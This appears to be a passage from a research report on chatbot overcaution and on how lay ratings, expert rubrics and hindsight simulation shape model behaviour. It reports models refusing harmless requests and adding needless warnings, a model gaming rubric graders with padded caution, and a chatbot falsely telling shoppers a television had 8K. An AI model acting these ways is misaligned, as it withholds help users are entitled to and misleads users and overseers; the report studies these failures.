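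Even when a developer asks for warmth, raters may also contribute to false reassurance. They may reward a warm style in conversations about presentations and breakups, where it does no harm. If warmth learned there also makes a model less willing to contradict a man who hopes his chest pain is stress, their approval will have helped cause the false reassurance, even though no rater chose a dangerous answer.

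## Trained models that warn or refuse when the hazard is small

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how much radiation her son will get when his class tours a nuclear power station. She also asks for podcasts for a 500-mile drive she is about to make overnight, after a full day's work. The drive is far more dangerous than the tour, but a chatbot that shared most people's sense of danger might answer the first question with several warnings and advice to ask a doctor, and the second with a cheerful list of podcasts.

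The warnings would be excessive, and the list of podcasts would leave out a useful sentence about driving while tired. This example is invented. The main benchmarks measure how often models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, and they don't compare dreaded hazards with familiar ones.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which sounds dangerous but only asks how to stop a program written in the Python programming language. Benchmarks contain many such requests and measure the share that a model refuses. XSTest, one of the best known, pairs safe requests with similarly worded unsafe ones. OR-Bench collects harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

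Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on these and two other benchmarks. AI judges sorted each answer as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe one. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
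| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

These models are small and old by current standards. Jordan (2026) found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* that by August 2026 newer commercial models refused few of the requests in the classic benchmarks. Models that take spoken questions can refuse much more often. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless questions and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Researchers choose these questions because they are likely to provoke refusals, so rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

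Refusal rates also don't measure excessive warnings. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a finer scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a response that scolds the user or refuses even safe related requests. An answer about the school tour that gave the radiation dose surrounded by warnings would score 1 or 2, and most benchmarks would not count it as a refusal.

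Many of the test questions have little to do with physical danger. Llama-3-8B, for example, refused to help someone set up a website for debate and free speech. So the benchmarks show that models react to suspicious wording, which is only indirect evidence that they overreact to dreaded hazards.

### Overcautious health answers

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that excessive caution about health is itself harmful, especially to people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which intrusive fears drive repeated checking or cleaning. Advice to watch for symptoms of an extremely unlikely disease can encourage the checking and lead to unnecessary medical tests or excessive washing that damages the skin.

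In August 2025, researchers put 21 questions to the web versions of three chatbots. In one, the user asked about rabies because a dog had passed close by on the road and they weren't sure whether it had touched them. Gemini 2.5 Flash advised treating any exposed skin and contacting medical authorities right away, while GPT-5 and Qwen said the risk was very low.

Another user had chest pain that doctors had examined more than 20 times and found harmless, and the doctors had advised against seeking more reassurance. GPT-5 advised this user not to go to the emergency department, suggested ways to manage anxiety, and added a caution about new or severe symptoms. Urging this user to get emergency care, as was right for the man with the tight chest, would have been too cautious.

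Gemini recommended unnecessary medical visits in 11 of its 21 answers (52%), GPT-5 in four (19%) and Qwen in none. This is weak evidence of how often chatbots recommend such visits. With so few questions, the margin of error on Gemini's figure is about 20 percentage points either way. Two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD, drew the questions from their own worries, and one of the data set's creators also labeled the answers.

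A second person checked ten answers. The average agreement between the two people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed perfectly about unnecessary visits, but only one of the ten answers had that label. Guo and colleagues acknowledge the small data set, the low agreement and the lack of professional opinions.

They also didn't measure whether the answers made anyone more anxious. They rely instead on older research, including a study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online, while people with low anxiety felt relieved. Overcautious answers may have similar effects, but the 21 questions can't show whether they do.

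An accurate answer can make someone with OCD feel safer and still do some harm. Guo and colleagues count such reassurance as neither good nor bad, because it relieves anxiety for a while but may slow recovery.

### How people judge harm in AI output

Raters might make models too cautious if they overestimate how harmful AI output is or how much it would bother other people. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports how 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, many of them violent, sexual or stereotyped. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale, once for how harmful or offensive they found the image and once for how they thought other people would find it.

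Of the raters, 79% gave higher scores on average for others than for themselves, and 11% did the opposite. Most differences were small. Only 24% of the raters gave scores for others that averaged more than half a point higher than those for themselves.

A company's raters may likewise prefer more caution for a stranger than for themselves, but the wording of the question could also explain the higher scores. Respondents had to say how harmful "any other people" would find the image, and someone who took this to mean the most sensitive viewer would give a higher score without being unduly worried about others.

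Raters mentioned fear 233 times in their written comments, more than any other emotion. Nearly half of these mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest group concerned images that the raters had judged harmless, such as distorted faces that some called scary. People can therefore find an image frightening without judging it harmful, although a third of the raters wrote no comments and the images posed no physical danger.

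In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) used the same ratings to compare groups. When a woman and a man rated the same kind of image, the probability that the woman found it more harmful to herself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters. Both differences were smaller when raters judged harm to others.

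Differences between individuals were much larger. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, all raters together scored 0.24 and women alone scored 0.25. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers more than 100,000 comparisons of chatbots up to June 2026, similarly reports that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. Hiring a different mix of raters would probably change a chatbot's caution only slightly on average, though it could matter for particular topics.

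Raters trained in safety policy were sometimes less cautious than the public. They called 24% of the images unsafe, and both they and two automated classifiers passed many stereotyped images that the more diverse public raters found harmful. However, Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each person's two scores in this comparison, which makes the public look more concerned.

### Whether raters reward refusals

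Refusals do very badly on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. If raters' fears caused refusals, refusals should do well in preference data like this. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary answers, which is below 50% because some comparisons end in ties. Against an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time. Refusals that cited a technical limitation did better, at 13%, so users seem to dislike something about ethical refusals besides the missing answer.

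The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive requests, such as those about something illegal. But the voters had written the requests themselves, and some wanted things that a model should refuse, so a refusal that lost a vote was not necessarily excessive.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared seven collections of preference data. They had a program find the features that most often distinguished two answers, then estimated how much more or less likely an answer with each feature was to win, after accounting for length. The features below are correlated with raters' choices and may not have caused them.

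| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |

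The raters behind HH-RLHF, an early collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, rewarded refusals of violent and illegal requests but disliked hedging in general. Training only on Arena votes would make refusals rarer, including justified ones. After Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples in the Arena data, a model trained on it scored 37% higher on safety. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that Arena votes, unlike other preference data, do little to encourage less harmful answers.

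The preference for optimism in the last row is closer to felt safety than to dread. It comes from conversations about values rather than hazards, but it suggests that raters would rather reward reassurance than warnings.

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly higher than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. Training with AI judges could therefore make a model refuse more often than its users would like, even if no human rater was afraid.

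People mind a partial answer less than a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants judged different ways of handling potentially harmful requests. General information without usable details drew less than half the negative reactions that flat refusals did. But when a request only sounds dangerous, even a partial answer withholds information for no reason.

### Policies, filters and legal worry

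There is better evidence that company policy leads to these warnings and refusals than that raters' dread does. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates were more similar within a family of models than between families, even when the models in a family differed in generation and size. This suggests that each developer's training has a lasting effect. But that training can include raters' preferences as well as company rules, so the finding doesn't separate their effects.

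*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals by OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models on more than 400 social issues. The tracking system could detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. This is more direct evidence that policies affect refusals, but it covers social issues rather than physical hazards.

Filters can block a message regardless of what the model would have said. Jordan recorded these blocks separately from the models' own refusals, because nothing said in the conversation can change them. Lipphardt and colleagues (2026) found that several companies' chatbots were more restrictive on their websites than through the interfaces that programmers use, which suggests that some of the caution comes from the product around the model. Retraining the model on better ratings would not change such a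 filter.

Fear of liability may explain overcautious answers, but this is largely untested. Guo and colleagues say that companies design such answers mainly to protect themselves from liability, but offer no evidence about any company's motives. A chatbot's warning would look the same whether the company added it because its lawyers feared a lawsuit or because its doctors feared a death.

Some excess caution may come from misunderstanding the request. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites earlier work that attributes refusals to models' attention to particular harmful words, or to requests that are ambiguous without more context. Guo's team told the chatbots about a small, deep wound from a softball bat and asked about rabies. Gemini usually recommended immediate medical attention because bats carry rabies, and Qwen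 responded similarly, while GPT-5 recognized that the bat might be sporting equipment. The team chose this example because it was striking and didn't count it in the results.

### Why one caution setting can't fix both errors

A developer can make a model more or less cautious overall, for example by changing its standing instructions or a filter's threshold. This helps if the model is equally wrong about every hazard, but not if it exaggerates some dangers and understates others.

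Suppose a warning is worthwhile when the risk of death is at least one in a million, and the model overestimates dreaded risks tenfold and underestimates familiar ones tenfold. These figures are invented. The table shows how high the true risk must be before the model warns, for each threshold it might apply to its own estimate.

| Estimate that triggers a warning | True risk, dreaded hazard | True risk, familiar hazard |
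|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first setting is right for dreaded hazards and the last for familiar ones, but no setting is right for both, because changing the threshold moves the two columns together and they always differ by a factor of 100. To give the mother better answers, the developer would have to correct the model's estimates of the two risks or set different thresholds for different topics.

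Even on a single topic, moving the threshold for warning reduces one error only by increasing the other. Guo and colleagues point out that a system that is poor at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones must warn about many harmless cases to miss few dangerous ones. They cite OR-Bench, which found that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between the two error rates they measured, but they tested only 21 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Still, Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors, which shows that a model can avoid one without committing the other.

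Instructions to be careful don't always make models refuse more, either. In *AOR-Bench*, some models refused more when told to scrutinize requests than when told to be helpful. In others, the instruction to scrutinize had little effect or reduced refusals of some kinds of request.

Some evidence suggests that one model can make both errors. ChatGPT Health, for instance, rated the urgency of many emergencies too low and that of many nonurgent cases too high. Making it more cautious in every case would reduce the first error but increase the second. However, those cases differed in urgency, not in how much people dread them.

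Advice on ordinary topics can also be too relaxed for some users. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to common questions about health and money. An AI judge that knew nothing about the user rated the answers 5 out of 7, or "safe". When the judge saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone ill, poor and isolated, the average fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users with few vulnerabilities, the same kind of advice scored 5 or 6.

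The researchers didn't validate the judge against human experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. They also tried adding up to five facts about the user to the question, choosing either facts that professionals considered relevant to safety or facts that users said they would likely mention. Neither set fully closed the gap.

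## Using expert judgments to correct lay ratings

If lay raters underestimate how often a tight chest means a heart attack, hiring more of them won't fix the error. Expert anchoring uses specialists' judgments on some items to correct or guide everyone else's ratings. The simplest way is to replace the lay raters with specialists, such as a cardiologist who compares the soothing answer with the urgent one, but then every comparison takes a specialist's time. Specialists can instead write rubrics, which AI judges apply to any number of answers. Or they can rate a small sample, called an anchor set, that lay raters have also rated. The company then measures how the two groups differ and adjusts the rest of the lay ratings for that difference.

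### Correcting 10,000 ratings with 500

Suppose lay raters judge whether 10,000 chatbot answers are safe to follow, and call 78% of them safe. The company then draws another 500 answers at random from the same source and has both lay raters and experts judge them. Lay raters call 80% of these anchors safe, and experts call 62% safe. By the experts' standard, lay raters are 18 percentage points too generous, so the corrected figure for the 10,000 answers is 78 − 18, or 60%. (All these numbers are invented.)

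Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, because it treats the cheap ratings as predictions of the expensive ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula, which in this case is

corrected share = expert share on anchors + λ × (lay share on the 10,000 − lay share on anchors)

where λ (lambda) is the weight given to the lay ratings. With λ at 1, the result is 60%. With λ at 0, the lay ratings don't count, and the result is the experts' own 62%.

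The margin of error depends mostly on how often the two groups disagree. Suppose lay raters alone say "safe" on 20% of the anchors and experts alone say it on 2%. The variance of the difference between their verdicts is then 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.18², or 0.1876, and the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.1876/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/10,000) = 0.039

or about 4 percentage points. Without the anchors, the company would have reported 78% with a margin of 0.8 points, which is very precise and, by the experts' standard, badly wrong. The same thing happened with real data in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), where intervals based on uncorrected predictions missed the true value in every application.

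The lay ratings contribute little to this estimate. The 500 expert ratings alone give 62% with a margin of 4.3 points. Adding the 10,000 lay ratings with the best choice of λ, about 0.62, gives 60.8% with a margin of 3.6 points. This improves precision about as much as 190 more expert ratings would. If lay verdicts had no relation to expert ones, they would add nothing, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms.

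### A correction that depends on the hazard

A reward model needs a label for each answer, but a corrected average doesn't show which answers the lay raters misjudged. On the anchors, experts agreed with 75% of the lay raters' "safe" verdicts and disagreed with 10% of their "unsafe" verdicts. The company could use these percentages as rough labels, 75% for an answer that lay raters called safe and 10% for one they called unsafe, but the labels would be the same for every topic.

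Suppose half of the 500 anchors concern dreaded hazards, such as radiation, and the other half concern familiar, controllable ones, such as ladders and painkillers. The figures below are invented to match the totals above.

| Anchors | Lay raters say safe | Experts say safe | Lay figure minus 18 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 on dreaded hazards | 68% | 72% | 50% |
| 250 on familiar, controllable hazards | 92% | 52% | 74% |

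Subtracting 18 points everywhere gives the right total but leaves each group's figure off by 22 points. The figure for dreaded hazards becomes less accurate than it was before the subtraction.

A better correction uses people's average ratings of each hazard's dread (*D*), familiarity (*F*) and controllability (*K*):

P(experts say safe) = σ(*a* + *b* × *L* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *F* + *e* × *K*)

*L* is 1 if lay raters called the answer safe and 0 if they didn't, and σ is the same logistic function that connects rewards to choices. The company chooses *a* to *e* to best fit the experts' verdicts on the anchors, then applies the formula to the other 10,000 answers. If *d* and *e* are negative, then for the same lay verdict, experts are less likely to approve an answer about a familiar or controllable hazard.

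The company should test the formula on anchors it didn't use for fitting, as Hussain's team did with words. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a method that trains a model on a small labeled set and then removes the remaining bias. The method gave more precise results than permanently setting aside some of the labels for training.

The correction can fail badly on topics that the anchors don't cover. Suppose the company took its anchors from older questions, none about wild mushrooms, and 400 of the 10,000 answers explain how to identify edible ones. If people see foraging as familiar and controllable, the formula will treat these answers like those about ladders and estimate that about half are safe. If a toxicologist would approve only 10%, its estimate is about 42 points too high, but the overall figure is off by less than 2 points. This overall error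 is well within the stated margin of error, which assumes that the anchors are a random sample.

Random sampling can still miss rare topics. A random set of 500 answers has a 61% chance of including none on a topic that accounts for one answer in 1,000. The company can deliberately add anchors on rare, deadly topics and give them less weight in the total, but each topic then needs many expert ratings. With 25 anchors, the margin of error for a topic would be about 17 points.

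In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) used a small expert-labeled set for the simpler purpose of choosing an AI model to label more messages. Four experts sorted 206 messages by type of mental health crisis, and the model that agreed with them most then labeled another 2,046. This method selects the best available model but doesn't correct its remaining mistakes.

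### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Correcting lay ratings this way treats expert judgment as the standard, which is hard to justify if experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the users' messages, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it.

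The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practicing together. Each then assessed all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them, for a total of 1,080 annotations. Each annotation contained eight scores from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The last column of the table shows the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers.

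| What they rated | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
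| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The correlation for all eight scales together was 0.269, and by convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the ratings of several raters increases it. If one rater's correlation is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a correlation of *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is 0.525 for these three psychiatrists. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries alone.

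A second statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.147 overall and −0.203 for boundaries, where the average scores of A and C differed by 1.69 points. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value as structured disagreement, but alpha can be negative just because one rater is much stricter, even if all three rank the answers in the same order.

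Both statistics also make the disagreement look larger than it would be in preference training. A typical score was only about half a point from the average of the three psychiatrists, and the correlations are low partly because most of the answers were similar in quality. If C is equally strict with two answers, the strictness doesn't affect which one C prefers. However, C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, so on that score C would have had no preference between the answers in most pairs.

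Disagreement was among the greatest where mistakes could be deadliest. Scores differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. The average difference was slightly higher for hallucinations, at 0.602, and lowest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.461. The six most disputed answers all concerned suicide or self-harm.

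The harm scores are hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most potential harm, because C's scores were the highest. But in the rubric they print, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least, unless C used the scale backwards.

### What an average hides

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good answer. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. C stressed that advice suited to one culture could be wrong for another.

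Psychiatrists' differing priorities can cancel out in an average. Suppose a user hints at suicide and three psychiatrists score the possible answers. One answer gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation, and it scores 5, 2 and 2. Another keeps the user talking but mentions professional help only vaguely, and it scores 2, 5 and 2. Both average 3, as does a bland answer that all three score 3. A reward model trained on the averages would treat the three answers as equally good. It could not learn that the psychiatrists disagreed strongly about two of them, or that an answer combining the crisis line with real engagement might have satisfied the first two psychiatrists.

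An average also depends on who is on the panel. If another psychiatrist with A's priorities joined, the crisis-line answer's average would rise to 3.5 and the other answer's would fall to 2.75. Adding raters makes the average steadier, but it doesn't determine what share of the panel should have A's priorities rather than B's. Jafari and colleagues call this a policy choice. They recommend having experts state their approach before they start, keeping the scores separate by approach, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behavior or human review.

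Their own example suggests that a better rubric could resolve some such disagreements, though they argue that neither better rubrics nor more discussion could. C gave high scores for boundaries only when the model explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if it didn't claim to be a therapist and suggested professional help. The rubric put both points on a single scale. Separate yes-or-no questions about whether the model said it was an AI and whether it recommended professional help would probably have produced close agreement on the facts, though the psychiatrists would still have had to decide how much each one mattered.

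The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it shows that such disagreement can happen but not how common it is. None of them rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement that looks principled could come from inconsistent ratings that they explained afterwards.

### Rubrics written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, divides medical judgment into many small questions of this kind. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an AI grader decides whether an answer meets it.

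*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by physicians applying some of these criteria. For each pairing of an answer with a criterion, two or more physicians judged whether the answer met the criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of pairings. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. Agreement was therefore only moderate, even on narrow yes-or-no questions.

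Differences in strictness were much less of a problem among the physicians than among the psychiatrists, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' judgments. Most of the variation came from particular combinations of physician, answer and criterion, and none of the factors the researchers measured explained it well.

Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the user's message was ambiguous or left out important context, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when medicine itself had no settled answer. They seem to agree fairly well on how to handle medical uncertainty, but less well when missing information leads them to imagine different patients. Disagreement was above average, at 25.8%, for emergency referrals, the kind of judgment that the man with the tight chest depends on. Because 94% of cases had only two judges, most disagreements left no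 majority to follow.

By 2026 OpenAI was using physicians' judgments on a much larger scale. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and that OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics for measuring its models. OpenAI also had physicians write answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated those answers below GPT-5.5 Instant's, and found that the model missed fewer warning signs and left out fewer needed referrals.

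Physicians' answers scored 43.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a newer test built from clinicians' own questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The same model family scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. These results are good evidence that models can write answers physicians approve of, but they don't measure what happens to patients who follow those answers.

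In November 2026, *InclusionMed* found that the original HealthBench no longer separated models well and used HealthBench Professional instead. Among ten leading models, the median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients but 55.5 for clinical decisions. This gap fits the worry that models' advice sounds better than it is, but only a few dozen questions tested communication. Psychiatry had the lowest median of six specialties, at 49.4, and the widest range, from 23.0 for Qwen3.8 Max to 70.2 for GPT-6 Astra. *InclusionMed* kept five of its initial 388 benchmarks, and none of the five mainly tests advice to patients and the public.

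### Training on rubrics

Researchers also use these criteria directly as rewards. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) starts from the physicians' criteria and adapts them during training. *Health-SCORE* (2026) turns question-specific criteria into general ones that can apply to new questions. *RubricsTree* (2026) trains only on criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as when to refer someone to emergency care. This makes the reward more consistent but leaves out the questions on which physicians disagree.

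A model trained and tested on the same kind of rubric may improve at earning points without giving better advice. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a small Qwen2.5 model and mostly AI-generated rubrics for medical questions. They trained one copy with a weak AI grader and another with a strong one, then had three more capable models check the results.

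Many of the gains made with the weak grader were false. By the end of training, all three checkers rejected 65% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, up from 39% early on. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the copy trained with the weak grader improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the copy trained with the strong grader kept improving.

But even the copy trained with the strong grader wrote worse answers in other respects. The checkers preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

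Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. About 90% of the points in their rubrics rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, compared with 76% in HealthBench. A model can earn such points through excess caution, by adding warnings to everything. It can also earn points for both empathy and referral by writing four calming paragraphs about stress and mentioning the ambulance in the fifth, even if the man with the tight chest stops reading after the second.

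The weak grader produced the same kind of false gains in two larger versions of the model. But all three versions are old, and Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run for each setting and relied on AI judges throughout. They also didn't test whether rebalancing the rubric, for example by deducting points when reassurance comes before urgent advice, would prevent the decline.

### Cost, caution and authority

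Experts are scarce, and halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many expert-rated anchors. OpenAI's 700,000 reviews come to as many as 2,700 for each physician in its network. Psychiatrists are especially scarce. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one per 100,000 inhabitants. Where people most need a chatbot because they have no psychiatrist, there are also the fewest psychiatrists to correct it.

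Experts may also be too cautious, since a doctor has more to fear from missing a heart attack than from sending a healthy man to hospital. Suppose 70% of the anchors are safe to follow but experts approve only 62%. The correction will then lower the lay raters' 78% to 60%, when the right figure is 68%. More anchors wouldn't reveal the error, because the same experts would rate them. It is unclear how common such caution is among people who rate chatbots. The psychiatrist who put safety first still gave the highest scores overall, and raters trained in safety policy were less worried than the public about some AI-generated images.

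Some of what experts rate isn't a question of expertise. In Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis, AI models classified about 70% of the physicians' criteria as normative, meaning about what an answer *should* be like. The models agreed only moderately on which criteria those were. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, caregivers and peer support workers may also have well-founded views of how an AI should behave. A psychiatrist knows more than they do about which symptoms precede a suicide attempt, but not necessarily about whether a lonely person should have to read a disclaimer in every reply.

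A company can limit the experts' authority by limiting what it asks them. A cardiologist could judge whether each answer to the man with the tight chest gives the right level of urgency, and lay raters could then choose the clearest and kindest of the answers that pass.

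## Rewarding models for what happened afterwards

Experts judge a chatbot's answer by what they expect to happen to someone who follows it, and, like lay raters, they rarely find out whether they were right. Developers could instead reward a model using outcome data, meaning records of what happened after people acted on its advice. Researchers have tried a simulated version of this with shopping advice, and others have trained forecasting models on real events. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for advice about physical danger, where serious harm is rare and often goes unrecorded.

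### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates advice before knowing its result has to guess how things will turn out, and the advice can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish the value people foresee from the value they would see in hindsight. In simplified notation:

foresight value = Σ *b*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as one where the man with the tight chest is having a heart attack. *U*(*s*) is how well things go for him in that state, given what he does after reading the answer. *b*(*s*) is the probability he assigns to that state after reading the answer, and *P*(*s*) is its probability according to a world model, a program that predicts outcomes without seeing the answer.

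Suppose an untreated heart attack counts as −100, a hospital visit as −2 whether or not he needs it, and a quiet night at home as 0. One man in 20 with his symptoms is having a heart attack. If the soothing answer convinces him the chance of a heart attack is only 1%, staying home seems worth −1, which is better than the −2 for going to hospital. At the true rate of 5%, staying home is worth −5, so hospital is the better choice. The soothing answer raised the foresight value of staying home by making him optimistic, but it could not change the hindsight value.

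Making raters live through the results of bad advice would be slow and often unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the results. A language model plays the user and decides what to do, a world model predicts what happens, and an evaluator chooses between two answers only after that. They call this Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS). The world model can be wrong, but its errors don't depend on the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the user.

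### Shopping, restaurants and courses

In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products, such as televisions. The chatbot sees each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but can't see which products have it. The other two tasks, recommending restaurants and online courses, have the same structure.

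Liang and colleagues score each customer's outcome with a measure they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the needed feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

They trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave all the feedback, so the training used no human ratings. In one version, the simulated customer judged the chatbot right after the conversation. In another, called partial hindsight, the customer learned whether the purchase had the needed feature before judging. In the results below for Llama-2-7B in the shop, PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model, and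 DPO is the shortcut that trains directly on the choices.

| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the information it had did not include that television's resolution. Satisfaction and utility also diverged in the restaurant and course tasks.

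The world model didn't have to be very good. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training, true utility under PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator. Training on shopping also affected accuracy on a set of tests for invented facts. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. A measure of sycophancy hardly changed.

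Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half using each. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
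| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. Their first ratings of the misleading chatbot had no significant correlation with true utility, so collecting more of those ratings would not have shown that it was misleading.

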